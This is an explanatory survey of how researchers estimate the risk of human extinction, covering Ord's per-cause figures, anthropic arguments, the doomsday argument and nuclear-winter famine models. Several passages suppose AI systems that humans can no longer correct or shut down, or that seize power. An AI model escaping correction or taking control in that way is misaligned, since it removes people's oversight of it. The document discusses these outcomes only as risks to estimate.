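# The risk of human extinction in the coming decades: who takes it seriously and why

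## What the claim says and how the risk is expressed

Human extinction is the death of every human being. Some possible causes are natural, such as an asteroid or comet impact, a supervolcano, or the explosion of a nearby star. Others come from human activity, chiefly nuclear weapons, climate change, engineered pathogens (germs altered to spread or kill more) and artificial intelligence. Researchers broadly agree that natural causes are very unlikely to end the species in the next hundred years, but they disagree widely about the man-made ones. Among people who have studied the matter, estimates of the chance of extinction within a lifetime range from below one in ten thousand to near certainty.

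Much of that gap is real disagreement about the world. Some of it arises because people use the same words for different outcomes, and quote numbers that cover different periods or are based on different assumptions about what humanity will do in the meantime.

### Four outcomes

Some forecasting studies define extinction as a world population below 5,000, which allows for a few scattered survivors.

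An existential catastrophe is a wider category than extinction. It also includes any permanent collapse or loss of humanity's prospects, such as a fall of civilisation that nobody reverses or a worldwide tyranny that nobody can overthrow. The philosopher Toby Ord, whose book *The Precipice* (2020) is the best-known survey of these dangers, dates such a catastrophe at the point of no return. In *#72* (Wiblin, Koehler and Harris, 2020), a podcast episode from 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation that Ord advises, he gives the example of an asteroid on course for Earth. The catastrophe happens at the last moment when someone could still have launched a deflection mission or begun to store enough food, even if nobody dies until the asteroid hits years later.

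The forecasting studies define a global catastrophe as an event in which more than 10% of the people alive die within five years, which today would mean over 800 million deaths. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) instead sets the threshold at about 10% of the world's people affected, with recovery still possible, and its examples include mass unemployment that destabilises whole economies.

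In the debate about AI, loss of control means that humans can no longer correct or shut down the AI systems that matter. This might lead to extinction, or it might leave people irrelevant but fairly comfortable for a long time. In principle, it might lead to nothing terrible, if the systems happened to pursue what people want.

The same person can give global catastrophe and human extinction very different probabilities without contradiction. Suppose a historian of the Cold War puts the chance of a large nuclear war this century at 20%, and expects such a war to kill well over a tenth of humanity, mostly through famine. The historian's probability of a global catastrophe from nuclear war is then also 20%. For humanity to go extinct, the famine would have to reach every island and every fishing village in the southern hemisphere, and nobody anywhere could find a way to eat. If the historian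 gives that one chance in 200 once the war happens, the probability of extinction by nuclear war is 0.1%. Real forecasters also separate the two outcomes, though less sharply. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) gives tournament medians of 20% for global catastrophe by 2100 and 6% for extinction among domain experts (people who work professionally on the risks). The medians among superforecasters (generalists with a proven record on short-term questions) are 9% and 1%.

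### A probability for something that happens once

A probability of human extinction this century is a degree of belief, a measure of how confident someone is given the evidence they have. Nobody can check it by repeated trials, as they could the chance of rolling a four on a die, because the century happens only once. Someone who puts the risk at 1 in 6 would be about as surprised by extinction as by rolling a four. Two people can look at the same evidence and arrive at different numbers without either making an arithmetic mistake. Humanity's survival to 2100 would not settle which number was better, since someone who put the risk at 1 in 6 also expected survival, at odds of five to one.

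Such estimates must still be consistent with one another. For instance, nobody can consistently rate extinction as more likely than existential catastrophe, because extinction is one kind of existential catastrophe. Numbers are also clearer than adjectives. Ord told Wiblin and colleagues that it would have been almost irresponsible to write a book calling these risks "serious" without saying whether that meant one in a million, like the risk of dying on a drive to the shops, or something much higher. Ord also kept these subjective estimates separate from the book's scientific figures, and did not expect the evidence in the book to compel every reader to accept them.

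Estimates also depend on assumptions about how people will respond to the risks. Ord's overall figure of 1 in 6 already allows for humanity noticing the danger and acting on it. If people mostly keep ignoring the risks, his guess is about 1 in 3. The comparison in the interview is to Russian roulette with two bullets in the gun, one of which we will probably take out.

Estimates for AI also often depend on a condition, and quoting them without it changes the claim. In *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, McAleese (2022) guessed that superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every kind of thinking, would have a 50% chance of causing an existential catastrophe if somebody built it that year, because little work had been done on alignment, the problem of making an AI system pursue what its makers or users intend. McAleese estimated, admittedly roughly,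 that each further year of such work might reduce the risk by about one percentage point.

### From a yearly risk to a risk over decades

The annual risk, or hazard rate, is the chance that an event happens in a given year, provided it has not happened before. Call it *p*. The chance of getting through one year is then 1 − *p*, the chance of getting through two is (1 − *p*) × (1 − *p*), and so on. The chance that the event happens at some point within *n* years is whatever remains:

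risk over *n* years = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

For an annual risk of 0.1%, the formula gives 1 − 0.999^25, or about 2.5%, over 25 years and about 7.2% over 75 years. Multiplying the annual risk by 75 would give 7.5%, which is slightly too high because the later years only count if humanity has survived the earlier ones. The difference hardly matters for small risks, but it is large for an annual risk of 1%, where multiplication gives 75% over 75 years and the correct figure is 53%.

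The formula can also convert a cumulative risk into an annual one. Ord's 1 in 6 over a century corresponds to about 0.18% a year, or roughly 4.5% over the next 25 years. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* adds the domain experts' estimate of a 5.1% chance of extinction by 2100 from causes other than engineered pandemics to a 25% chance that AI transforms the economy by then, which gives a 30.1% chance that present conditions end within 77 years. If the annual risk is constant, present conditions have a 99.54% chance of continuing each year.

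The risk per century greatly affects humanity's chances over long periods, which is why Ord thinks the present period of danger cannot last. At 1 in 6 per century, humanity has about a 40% chance of getting through five centuries and a 16% chance of getting through ten. At 1 in 100 per century, the chance of getting through ten is 90%, and reducing the risk would not be very urgent.

All of this assumes that *p* stays the same from year to year. For asteroids that is about right. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls such dangers state risks: they build up for as long as humanity remains exposed. A step risk comes with a single transition, and McAleese puts superintelligence in this class. The danger would jump when the first such system appeared and then stop growing, because either the catastrophe would have happened or an aligned superintelligence would be on hand to deal with the remaining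 threats. (That is a tidy picture. Nothing guarantees that there will be only one dangerous transition.)

A yearly average hides the timing of a step risk. A 10% risk over a century, spread evenly, puts only 2.6% in the first 25 years. But in his 2026 essay *Broad Timelines*, Ord gives 2038 as the median date for AI powerful enough to take over the world if it were misaligned, with an 80% range of 3 to 100 years. Someone who holds that view and thinks early and late arrivals are equally dangerous should put more than half of the century's AI risk before 2038.

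### How the subject became a field of study

The atomic bomb made human extinction a practical concern. In 1945 the philosopher Bertrand Russell wrote that mankind would either perish or have to acquire "some slight degree of common sense", and in 1950 the physicist Leo Szilard suggested that a bomb jacketed with cobalt could make the planet unlivable. In the early 1980s scientists proposed a more definite mechanism, the nuclear winter hypothesis, in which smoke from burning cities would block sunlight and ruin harvests around the world. The astronomer Carl Sagan, who helped develop the hypothesis, made a moral argument in 1983 that later writers took up. He argued that a count of the dead leaves out most of the loss, because extinction also prevents all future generations from existing.

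These arguments still concerned only one weapon. In *The End of the World* (1996), the philosopher John Leslie treated extinction as a subject of its own with many possible causes, and gave humanity a 70% chance of surviving the next five centuries. Leslie relied partly on the much disputed doomsday argument, which takes a person's place in the order of all human births as evidence of how many births are still to come. In *Our Final Hour* (2003), Martin Rees, then Britain's Astronomer Royal, gave present civilisation no better than even odds of reaching 2100. Bostrom introduced the term "existential risk" in 2002 and in 2005 founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, which closed in 2024. Ord worked there when *The Precipice* came out in March 2020. The subject had spread well beyond philosophy departments by 2023, when leading AI scientists signed a public statement on the risk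 of extinction from AI.

### Ord's estimates by cause

*The Precipice* gives a figure for each cause over the next hundred years. Wiblin and colleagues read out most of these figures. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates*, a 2020 post by a researcher writing as MichaelA, discusses the rest.

| Cause | Chance of existential catastrophe within 100 years |
|---|---|
| Stellar explosion | 1 in 1,000,000,000 |
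| Asteroid or comet | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Supervolcano | 1 in 10,000 |
| Naturally arising pandemic | 1 in 10,000 |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 |
| Other environmental damage | 1 in 1,000 |
| Other man-made risks, such as nanotechnology or a lasting dystopia | 1 in 50 |
| Man-made risks nobody has foreseen | 1 in 30 |
| Engineered pandemic | 1 in 30 |
| Unaligned AI | 1 in 10 |
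| All causes together | 1 in 6 |

The separate figures add up to about 19%, which is consistent with 1 in 6 given how roughly Ord rounded them. AI makes up more than half of the sum, and AI, engineered pandemics and the two catch-all rows together make up 98%. So almost the whole total comes from things that have never happened, some of which nobody has thought of yet, while the dangers that scientists can measure contribute very little.

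Ord built the AI figure from two guesses: a 50% chance that somebody creates something more intelligent than humanity this century, and a 20% chance that humanity then loses control of its future. If the second guess were 2% instead, the AI risk would fall from 10% to 1%, and the total would fall to about 1 in 10.

Ord warned that each estimate could easily be three times too high or too low. MichaelA found even that surprisingly precise for such a topic, and suspected that it might be more honest to admit uncertainty across orders of magnitude. A commenter pointed out that rounding to the nearest power of ten implies a factor of three. The post also notes that "unaligned AI" has no sharp boundary. The term clearly covers a system that seizes power, but Ord doesn't quite say whether the 1 in 10 also covers a slow handover of decisions to machines, or a dictator with an obedient AI.

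Others then repeated Ord's total of 1 in 6 without its definition. Andrew Leigh, an Australian politician, cited it in a speech in Melbourne. *Is there really a 1 in 6 chance of human extinction* (2023), an article prompted partly by that speech, used "extinction" in its headline instead of "existential catastrophe", though Ord has never given 1 in 6 as the chance that everyone dies.

In *The Precipice Revisited* (February 2024), Ord reassessed the four best-known risks. He judged that climate risk had fallen, because the worst emissions path now looked unrealistic and scientists had narrowed the range of likely warming. Nuclear risk had risen because of the invasion of Ukraine, the approaching end of the last arms treaty between the United States and Russia, and the withdrawal of the largest funder of arms control work. Some developments had raised the risks from pandemics and AI, while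 others had lowered them. Ord offered no new numbers, reasoning that the old ones were so coarse that none of the risks had changed enough to require an update.

The 2026 essay is slightly at odds with that. Its 80% range implies about a 90% chance of transformative AI within a hundred years, whereas in the book Ord assumed a 50% chance of something more intelligent than humanity this century. If the two thresholds are roughly the same and the 20% chance of losing control still holds, his estimate of the risk from AI would now be 18%. Ord has not drawn that conclusion, and he may well have changed the 20% guess too.

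### The range of views

Other estimates fall far above and far below Ord's. Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun shared the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, for the same line of research, but their estimates differ by a factor of at least a thousand. Hinton told BBC radio in December 2024 that AI had a 10 to 20% chance of causing human extinction within thirty years, while LeCun thinks AI is less likely to wipe us out than an asteroid. Ben Garfinkel, a colleague of Ord's at Oxford, broadly accepted the other entries in Ord's table but put the risk from AI at 1% or less. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, believes nobody can control a superintelligence indefinitely and considers disaster almost certain.

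People who publish their own estimates are not a random sample. In a 2016 survey that McAleese cites, the median expert gave a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome from AI that matches humans. The percentages below are also not directly comparable. Leslie's 30% is higher than Ord's 1 in 6, but it covers five centuries, and the annual risk it implies is less than half of Ord's.

| Who | Date | Chance | Outcome meant | Time span |
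|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yann LeCun | 2024 | Below 0.01% | AI wipes out humanity | Not stated |
| Ben Garfinkel | 2020 | 0.1–1% | Existential catastrophe from AI | 100 years |
| Geoffrey Hinton | 2024 | 10–20% | Extinction from AI | 30 years |
| Toby Ord | 2020 | About 17% | Existential catastrophe, any cause | 100 years |
| Nick Bostrom | 2002 | At least 25% | Existential catastrophe, any cause | Not stated |
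| John Leslie | 1996 | 30% | Extinction, any cause | 500 years |
| Martin Rees | 2003 | At least 50% | Present civilisation does not survive | To 2100 |
| McAleese | 2022 | 50% | Existential catastrophe, if someone had built superintelligence in 2022 | Soon afterwards |
| Roman Yampolskiy | 2024 | 99.9% | AI wipes out humanity | 100 years |

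## What humanity's survival so far can show

Humans have always lived with asteroids, volcanoes and disease, and none of these has killed everyone. If such dangers carried a high annual risk of extinction, humanity would be very unlikely to have survived this long. This reasoning supports a low upper limit on natural risk, but it is almost no help in estimating the risk from dangers that have existed for only a single lifetime.

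### A ceiling on natural risk

Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, worked out how low the ceiling is. They treat extinction as an event with a constant rate μ per year, an assumption that fits the fossil record of many groups of species fairly well. For rates this small, μ is practically the same number as the annual risk. The chance of surviving for *t* years is

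P(survive *t* years) = e^(−μ*t*)

where e is about 2.718. With *t* known and μ unknown, the same expression gives the likelihood of a rate, meaning how probable humanity's survival would have been if that rate were the true one.

Fossils from Ethiopia show that *Homo sapiens* has existed for about 200,000 years. If the annual risk of extinction were 1 in 1,000, the chance of surviving this long would be a decimal point followed by 86 zeros and a 1. At 1 in 14,000 a year, the chance is about one in a million, and Snyder-Beattie and colleagues regard higher rates as practically ruled out. At 1 in 87,000, the chance is one in ten, so we can be only modestly confident that the true rate is lower.

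Both figures are upper limits. Rates close to zero fit the record best, and the true rate may be far below either figure. Calculating the probability that the rate is above the limit would also require a judgment about how plausible different rates were before considering the record, so "one in ten" does not mean that this probability is 10%.

An earlier starting point gives a lower ceiling:

| Counting from | Years survived | Ceiling at one in ten | Per century | Ceiling at one in a million | Per century |
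|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ethiopian fossils of modern humans | 200,000 | 1 in 87,000 a year | 0.12% | 1 in 14,000 a year | 0.7% |
| Moroccan fossils, slightly more primitive | 315,000 | 1 in 137,000 | 0.07% | 1 in 23,000 | 0.44% |
| Split from the Neanderthals | 588,000 | 1 in 255,000 | 0.04% | 1 in 43,000 | 0.23% |
| Origin of the genus *Homo* | 2 million | 1 in 870,000 | 0.01% | 1 in 140,000 | 0.07% |

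The last row deserves some caution because it records the survival of the genus *Homo*, not of any one species, and several *Homo* species died out during those two million years. But even the first row implies a natural extinction risk below 1% per century.

If the rate has varied over time, the ceiling applies to its average. The method also assumes that natural dangers are no worse for people now than they were for their ancestors.

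### The worry that only survivors can look back

Any species that studies its own history will find that it has survived so far, however dangerous that history was. *Anthropic Shadow* (Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2010) argued that people therefore systematically underestimate the frequency of catastrophes that destroy observers. *How unlikely is a doomsday catastrophe?* (Tegmark and Bostrom, 2005) had already raised the same problem for planets. If intelligent life needs over four billion years to evolve, any intelligent species will find that its planet has lasted that long, even if most planets are sterilised much sooner.

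Snyder-Beattie and colleagues tested how badly this could distort their ceiling. They suppose that early humans had to pass some further step, such as language or science, before anyone could study the record, and they model its timing in four ways:

- The step happens by chance, with the same probability every year.
- It happens by chance, but the probability rises over time, perhaps because populations grow.
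- It requires several chance steps in sequence.
- It takes a fixed amount of time, with no element of chance.

Under the simplest model, the distortion is small no matter how improbable the step is. If species needed a million years on average to develop science but typically died out after a thousand, nearly all of them would disappear without producing a scientist. The rare exceptions would have developed science very quickly, so their scientists would look back on roughly a thousand years of survival. Human scientists look back on about 200,000 years, which makes such a high extinction rate hard to believe. In the most extreme case, where the step almost never happens, the likelihood becomes (1 + μ*t*)e^(−μ*t*). The one-in-ten ceiling then rises from 1 in 87,000 to about 1 in 51,000, and the one-in-a-million ceiling from 1 in 14,000 to about 1 in 12,000.

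The result changes completely if science always takes exactly 195,000 years to appear. Every scientist would then find at least 195,000 years of past survival whatever the extinction rate, so only the last 5,000 years would count as evidence. The models with rising probability or several steps can produce nearly the same effect, but only if early science is almost impossible. For example, if there are sixteen steps and they happen slowly enough to undermine the ceiling, the chance of science appearing within 10,000 years is below one in a trillion.

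Snyder-Beattie and colleagues think nobody should be that confident. They point out that some people in Africa were making art and advanced tools by 164,000 years ago, more than 100,000 years before similar behaviour became widespread in Europe and western Asia. Culture evidently did not develop to a timetable. (Art and stone blades are a long way from fossil dating, however, and farming, on which every scientific society has depended, began only after the last ice age.)

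Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, argues that there is no bias to correct. Suppose some volcanic eruptions would end all life. Worlds where life survives will tend to show fewer eruptions in their geological record than the true rate would produce, which is a reason to raise the estimate of that rate. But life is also more likely to survive where eruptions are rare, which is a reason to lower it. Thomas shows that the two effects cancel, so the observed frequency of eruptions is as good a guide to the true rate as the frequency of heads in a long series of tosses is to a coin's chance of landing heads.

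*A Pin and a Balloon* argues that the main replies of this kind fail, and that Earth's climate may be closer to a deadly tipping point than its long stability suggests. A minimum waiting time is more plausible for the billions of years before intelligent life than for the short history of one species, so the upper limit on the risk of human extinction seems more reliable than similar claims about the planet.

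### Asteroids, volcanoes and other mammals

The fossil record of other species offers a check that depends much less on human survival. The highest estimate for mammals that Snyder-Beattie and colleagues collected is 1.8 extinctions per million species-years, or about 1 in 560,000 per species per year. *Homo erectus* lasted over 1.7 million years. The median species on the human branch of the family tree lasted about 620,000 years, or 970,000 after a correction for gaps in the fossil record. These figures are all consistent with the ceiling of 1 in 87,000. But the highest mammal rate is above 1 in 870,000, which is another reason not to rely too heavily on the strictest version of the ceiling.

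Geologists and astronomers can also estimate how often particular disasters happen. The intervals below come from the same paper, and the last column gives the corresponding chance of at least one event in a century.

| Event | Average interval | Chance in a century |
|---|---|---|
| Supervolcano ejecting 1,000 km³ of material | 17,000 to 1.1 million years | 1 in 170 to 1 in 11,000 |
| Asteroid at least 1 km across | 500,000 years | 1 in 5,000 |
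| Asteroid at least 5 km across | 6 million years | 1 in 60,000 |
| Flood basalt, a vast outpouring of lava | 32 million years | 1 in 320,000 |
| Dangerous supernova | 100 million years | 1 in 1 million |
| Dangerous gamma-ray burst | 170 million years | 1 in 1.7 million |

These are the chances of each event occurring, and most such events would leave survivors. Supervolcanic eruptions are the only events listed that might happen more often than once in 87,000 years, and humans have already survived the most severe one of the past two million years, at Toba in Indonesia about 74,000 years ago. Archaeologists have found communities in South Africa that thrived both before and after it, and most great apes show no sign of a population crash at the time. These findings count against an earlier view among some researchers that Toba nearly wiped out humanity.

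Asteroids one kilometre across may be too small to cause even a global catastrophe. Impacts that would throw up enough dust to seriously disrupt photosynthesis happen about once every 15 million years. Astronomers have found over 90% of the large asteroids that pass near Earth, and none of those is on course to hit it, so the risk for the coming century is lower than the long-run average.

### Modern fragility

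Seth Baum, a researcher on catastrophic risk, objects that the people who survived past hazards lived very differently from people today. A solar storm like the one that disrupted telegraphs in 1859 may come once every century or few centuries. Foragers would have noticed little more than the aurora, whereas a modern country could lose its power grid. A new disease that would once have died out with a single isolated band can now spread around the world by air travel. A small asteroid exploding in the atmosphere could be mistaken for a nuclear attack and provoke retaliation. Baum also imagines a future in which civilisation collapses and survival depends on subsistence farming, but no subsistence farmers are left.

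This is a serious objection to any claim that nature poses little threat to civilisation, which is only about 10,000 years old and has never before depended on worldwide supply chains. It is a weaker objection to the claim about extinction. There are now eight billion people, spread across every continent, and their numbers, medicine and stored food surely make some natural dangers less deadly. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues acknowledge that modern conditions could make a natural danger worse. They calculate that for natural disease to carry a 1 in 1,000 annual risk of extinction, modern life would have to have made it between 14 and 870 times as dangerous, depending on which ceiling on the natural risk one uses. Most of that risk would then effectively be man-made.

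### Eighty-one years with the bomb

The formula gives a very different answer for nuclear weapons, which have existed only since 1945. With *t* = 81 years, the rate that keeps a relative likelihood of one in ten is

μ = ln(10) / 81 ≈ 0.028, or about 2.8% a year

81 years of survival is not nearly enough to rule out a rate of extinction risk that would give humanity a 94% chance of dying out within a century.

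People sometimes cite humanity's survival through eighty years of nuclear danger as evidence that the risk of extinction is low. It is strong evidence against an annual risk of 10%, since the chance of surviving that long would then be about 1 in 5,000. It is much weaker evidence against more moderate estimates. At Ord's estimate of 1 in 6 per century, humanity would have had an 86% chance of surviving from 1945 to today, compared with 100% if there were no risk at all. Survival therefore favors the no-risk view over Ord's only slightly.

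Humanity has lived with the risk of engineered pathogens for an even shorter time, and it has no record of surviving alongside superintelligence. If the risk from AI would rise in a sudden step, surviving the years before that step is no evidence of how large the risk would be after it.

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues nonetheless conclude that man-made risks are probably greater than natural ones. They cite President Kennedy's guess that the odds of nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis were "somewhere between one out of three and even". If 0.1% of nuclear wars ended in extinction, the risk of extinction that year would have been over four times their most conservative ceiling for natural risk. But the 0.1% is an assumption, and they admit that this part of their case relies far more on speculation.

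### The doomsday argument

The doomsday argument, which Leslie relied on in *The End of the World*, is more ambitious because it is meant to forecast how long humanity will last. The astrophysicist Brandon Carter thought of it first but did not publish it. Leslie published it in 1989, and the astrophysicist J. Richard Gott published his own version in 1993. Bostrom describes both versions in *The Doomsday Argument*, a chapter of his book *Anthropic Bias* (2002). They share the idea that people should reason as if they were a random sample of all the humans who will ever live.

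Leslie's version uses Bayes' rule, the standard method for revising a probability given new evidence. Bostrom gives an example with two possible futures. In the short one, 200 billion people are ever born. In the long one, humanity spreads through the galaxy and the total reaches 200 trillion. Suppose someone considers the known dangers and gives the short future a 5% chance and the long one 95%.

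The new evidence is that person's birth rank, or place in the order of all human births. The Population Reference Bureau's *How Many People Have Ever Lived on Earth?* estimates that there have been about 117 billion births. Nearly half of them fall before the year 1, a period for which population figures are mostly guesswork, but the exact number hardly matters here. A random member of the short future has a 1 in 200 billion chance of holding any given rank, and a random member of the long future has a 1 in 200 trillion chance. The rank is therefore a thousand times more probable if the future is short:

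P(short | rank) = (0.05 × 1,000) / (0.05 × 1,000 + 0.95 × 1) ≈ 98%

So a 5% chance has become near certainty. *A Primer on the Doomsday Argument*, also by Bostrom, describes a total of 200 billion people as extinction within the next century, but at today's rate of about 130 million births a year, the remaining 83 billion births would take some 640 years.

If humanity ended within a century, the total number of people ever born would be about 130 billion. Suppose we add this as a third possibility, with a prior chance of 1%, and reduce the 200-billion future to 4%. After we update on birth rank, extinction within a century has a 27% chance, the 200-billion future has 71%, and the galactic future has 2%. Birth rank is strong evidence against the galactic future, but weak evidence about whether extinction is decades or centuries away. The 200-billion future was four times as likely as extinction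 within a century before the update, and it is still more than twice as likely afterward.

Gott's version uses no prior estimate of the dangers. If people today are observing humanity at a random moment in its existence, there is a 95% chance that this moment falls in the middle 95% of that existence, and therefore that humanity's future will last between 1/39 and 39 times as long as its past. *Implications of the Copernican principle for our future prospects* (1993) uses this to give the species a total lifespan of 0.2 to 8 million years, and Gott later put the remaining time at between 5,100 and 7.8 million years. By the same reasoning, the chance of extinction in the next hundred years is only about 1 in 2,000.

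Counting births instead of years gives an earlier estimate for human extinction, because so many births are recent. Scientific American's *Math predicts humans could go extinct in about 17,000 years* explains a calculation that gives a 95% chance that no more than 2.34 trillion people will ever be born. At the present birth rate, humanity would reach that total in 17,100 years. A falling birth rate, or much longer lives, would make that date later.

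Bostrom's main criticism is that Gott's method ignores everything else people know. Someone who has just loaded explosives into a truck to blow up Stonehenge should not use its age to estimate how much longer it will stand.

### The main replies

Olum (2000), in *The doomsday argument and the number of possible observers*, defends a reply that removes the effect entirely. According to the self-indication assumption, a person's existence is evidence that many people exist. People in the two-future example should therefore weight each future's probability by the number of people in it before they consider their birth rank. This cuts the probability of the short future from 5% to about 0.005%. Learning their rank then favours the short future by a factor of a thousand, which returns its probability to exactly 5%, the ordinary estimate of the dangers.

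Olum compares this to an experiment that draws either ten or a thousand subjects at random from a large pool, depending on a coin toss. Anyone drawn should suspect that the experimenter drew a thousand. The doomsday argument works only if a person would have been included whichever way the coin fell, and it is hard to see why anyone's existence should be guaranteed in that way. Olum also describes an absurd consequence of the argument. Suppose humanity firmly resolved to colonise space if, and only if, a nearby star exploded. The explosion would then lead to a vast future population, so the doomsday argument implies that humanity's plan would make the explosion improbable.

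Leslie and Bostrom reject the self-indication assumption. It implies, oddly, that before checking their birth rank, people should be almost certain that humanity has an enormous future, just because they exist.

*Apocalypse Now?* (Simpson, 2016) gives a version meant to hold with or without that assumption. Many observers could live in a few huge civilisations or in many small ones, so favouring hypotheses with more observers gives no reason to expect ours to be huge. In Simpson's model, the chance that humanity ends within the next *B* births is *B* / (*B* + *r*), where *r* is the number of births so far. Simpson gets a 13% chance that humanity does not survive the 21st century, and even odds of lasting about 700 years. With 117 billion past births and 130 million more each year, the formula gives a 2.7% chance that humanity ends in the next 25 years.

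Those numbers rely on treating the typical size of a civilisation as almost completely unknown. If someone knew how large civilisations usually grow, then under Simpson's general equation, birth rank would rule out only totals smaller than the number of people already born.

Another problem is that the answer depends on the reference class, the group from which a person is supposed to be a random sample. It might be all humans, all intelligent beings, or only people capable of following the argument. Simpson thinks this is harmless, since each group gives a forecast for that group. In the same way, someone can use their place of birth to estimate how many people live further north in their city, their country or the world, provided they don't pick a boundary because it happens to be close. But a group can end without humanity ending. If the group is people like us, it could end because our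 descendants had changed too much to belong to it.

Bostrom thinks the doomsday argument ultimately fails. *Against Anthropic Shadow* traces his rejection to this dependence on the reference class and raises the same objection to the supposed bias in the survival record. In *Doomsday rings twice*, Mogensen (2019) examines a related argument that starts from how unlikely it is that we are among the most important people who will ever live. If humanity had a long future, living at such a crucial time would put us among them, so perhaps the future is short. Mogensen thinks this argument avoids the crucial flaw in Leslie's version but that there is still a way to resist its conclusion.

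Even on Leslie's account, birth rank can only adjust an existing estimate of extinction risk. Leslie based his starting estimate on evidence about particular dangers, including nuclear war and disease, and anyone who rejects the doomsday argument has to rely on the same evidence.

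## Models of nuclear war, climate change and pandemics

Since the survival record is little help with man-made dangers, researchers have to start from a war, a rise in temperature or an outbreak and estimate how it would kill people, how many would die and whether anyone would be left. The most detailed models of this kind are of nuclear war.

### From burning cities to famine

Nuclear explosions alone could not kill everyone. In 2022 a team led by Lili Xia, a climate scientist at Rutgers University, modelled a war with 4,400 warheads. In the model, the explosions killed 360 million people, and many more died later, mostly in countries that no bomb had hit.

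In a nuclear war, burning cities would give off black soot. Rain washes the soot out within weeks if it stays low, but if it rises above the weather, roughly 12 km up, sunlight heats it and lifts it higher. It then spreads around the world and stays in the atmosphere for years. The ground below becomes darker, colder and drier, and harvests fail.

Xia's team put six different amounts of soot into a climate model, passed the resulting temperatures, sunlight and rainfall to models of crops and fisheries, and worked out how many people each country could still feed at the end of the second year. Scientific American's *Nuclear War Could Spark Global Famine* reported the worst case, with 5 billion people on the brink of death. The full set of results covers a very wide range. (The Hiroshima bomb had a yield of about 15 kilotons.)

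| War | Warheads | Soot, million tonnes | Killed directly | Without food after two years | Share of population |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| India–Pakistan | 100 of 15 kilotons | 5 | 27 million | 255 million | 4% |
| India–Pakistan | 250 of 15 kilotons | 16 | 52 million | 926 million | 14% |
| India–Pakistan | 250 of 50 kilotons | 27 | 97 million | 1.4 billion | 21% |
| India–Pakistan | 250 of 100 kilotons | 37 | 127 million | 2.1 billion | 31% |
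| India–Pakistan | 500 of 100 kilotons | 47 | 164 million | 2.5 billion | 37% |
| United States and allies–Russia | 4,400 of 100 kilotons | 150 | 360 million | 5.3 billion | 80% |

The often quoted figure of over 2 billion deaths from a war between India and Pakistan comes from the two largest simulated versions of that war, in which every warhead is almost seven times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb.

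In the smallest war, the world's croplands cool by up to 1.5°C and the calories from major crops fall by 7% over the first five years, a bigger shortfall than any since UN records began in 1961. In the largest war, croplands cool by almost 15°C and crop calories are down by about 90% in the third and fourth years. Other models of the same two cases give similar results. In an earlier simulation of the large war, which Eos described, about 75% less sunlight reached the ground and rainfall dropped by 58%. In a separate model of corn, which PreventionWeb reported, the world's harvest fell by 7% after a regional war and 80% after a global one.

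The death tolls also depend on assumptions about how people would behave. Xia's team assumed that all international food trade stops and that people eat their stored food in the first year, along with half of the grain now grown for livestock. Within each country, some people get enough to stay active, about 1,900 kilocalories a day, and everyone else gets nothing. The team also assumed that farmers do not switch to hardier crops or move to warmer land. Under these assumptions, the soot from the largest modelled war between India and Pakistan could starve 2.5 billion people. In principle, there would be enough food for everyone after the same war if the survivors gave all the livestock grain to people, wasted nothing and shared food equally around the world.

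Nobody expects sharing on that scale, and the model also omits much that would make the outcome worse. Farmers would lack fuel and fertiliser, ozone loss would let through more ultraviolet light, and fallout would contaminate some land. Robock, Xia and Mian (2026), in *Willful ignorance of the global impact of nuclear war*, argue that current models probably underestimate the harm for these reasons. They now estimate about 6 billion famine deaths in the large war. The increase seems to reflect population growth more than a bleaker model, since the new estimate is roughly the same share of today's 8 billion people as the earlier one was of the 6.7 billion in the 2022 study.

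### The dispute over soot

All of these results start with soot already high in the atmosphere, and scientists disagree about how much would get there. *The Impact of a Regional Nuclear Conflict between India and Pakistan* (Hess, 2020) compares two teams that used the same climate model to study the same war but reached opposite conclusions. In that war, each country explodes fifty Hiroshima-sized bombs over the other's cities.

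In 2014, Mills and colleagues modelled the effects of 5 million tonnes of soot, starting between 9 and 13.5 km up. They based that height on simulations of smoke from the bombing of Hamburg in the Second World War and from a large Canadian wildfire. Their model gave the coldest surface temperatures in a thousand years and ozone losses of 20 to 50% over populated areas.

Reisner, D'Angelo and colleagues at Los Alamos, one of the laboratories that design American nuclear weapons, simulated the fires themselves in *Climate impact of a regional nuclear weapons exchange* (2018). The simulated fires produced about 3.7 million tonnes of soot, but the vast majority stayed below 12 km, and rain soon removed most of it. The effect on temperature was small and lasted no more than five years, and none of the simulations produced a nuclear winter. When the team instead put 5 million tonnes of soot at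 the height the other researchers had assumed, they got much the same cooling as those researchers had. The two sides therefore agree fairly well about how soot affects the climate, and disagree mainly about how much soot the fires would send that high.

Alan Robock, a Rutgers climatologist who has worked on nuclear winter since the 1980s, objected with two colleagues that Los Alamos had simulated the wrong kind of fire. In a firestorm, many fires merge into a single column that draws in air from all sides and carries smoke very high, as happened at Hiroshima, Hamburg and Dresden. A firestorm needs at least 40 kg of burnable material per square metre. The Los Alamos team used data from a suburb of Atlanta, partly because a weapons laboratory was reluctant to name a foreign city as a target. By Robock's calculation, the suburb had about 9 kg per square metre. The team also simulated a dry,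 stable atmosphere, which leaves out the heat that condensing water adds to a rising plume. Their simulation stopped after 40 minutes, though the wartime fires burned for hours.

Reisner's team replied with two new simulations. With 40 kg of fuel per square metre, the fire made about twice as much soot as before. With 720 kg, it made only about six times as much, because the fire used up the oxygen around it. The team also said it had counted all the burned fuel as soot, which overstated the amount by a factor of 10 to 100. The two corrections together imply between 0.2 and 2.2 million tonnes of soot, well below the 5 million tonnes in dispute. The team doubted that firestorms would form in Indian and Pakistani cities, because the blast would turn concrete buildings into rubble, which smoulders.

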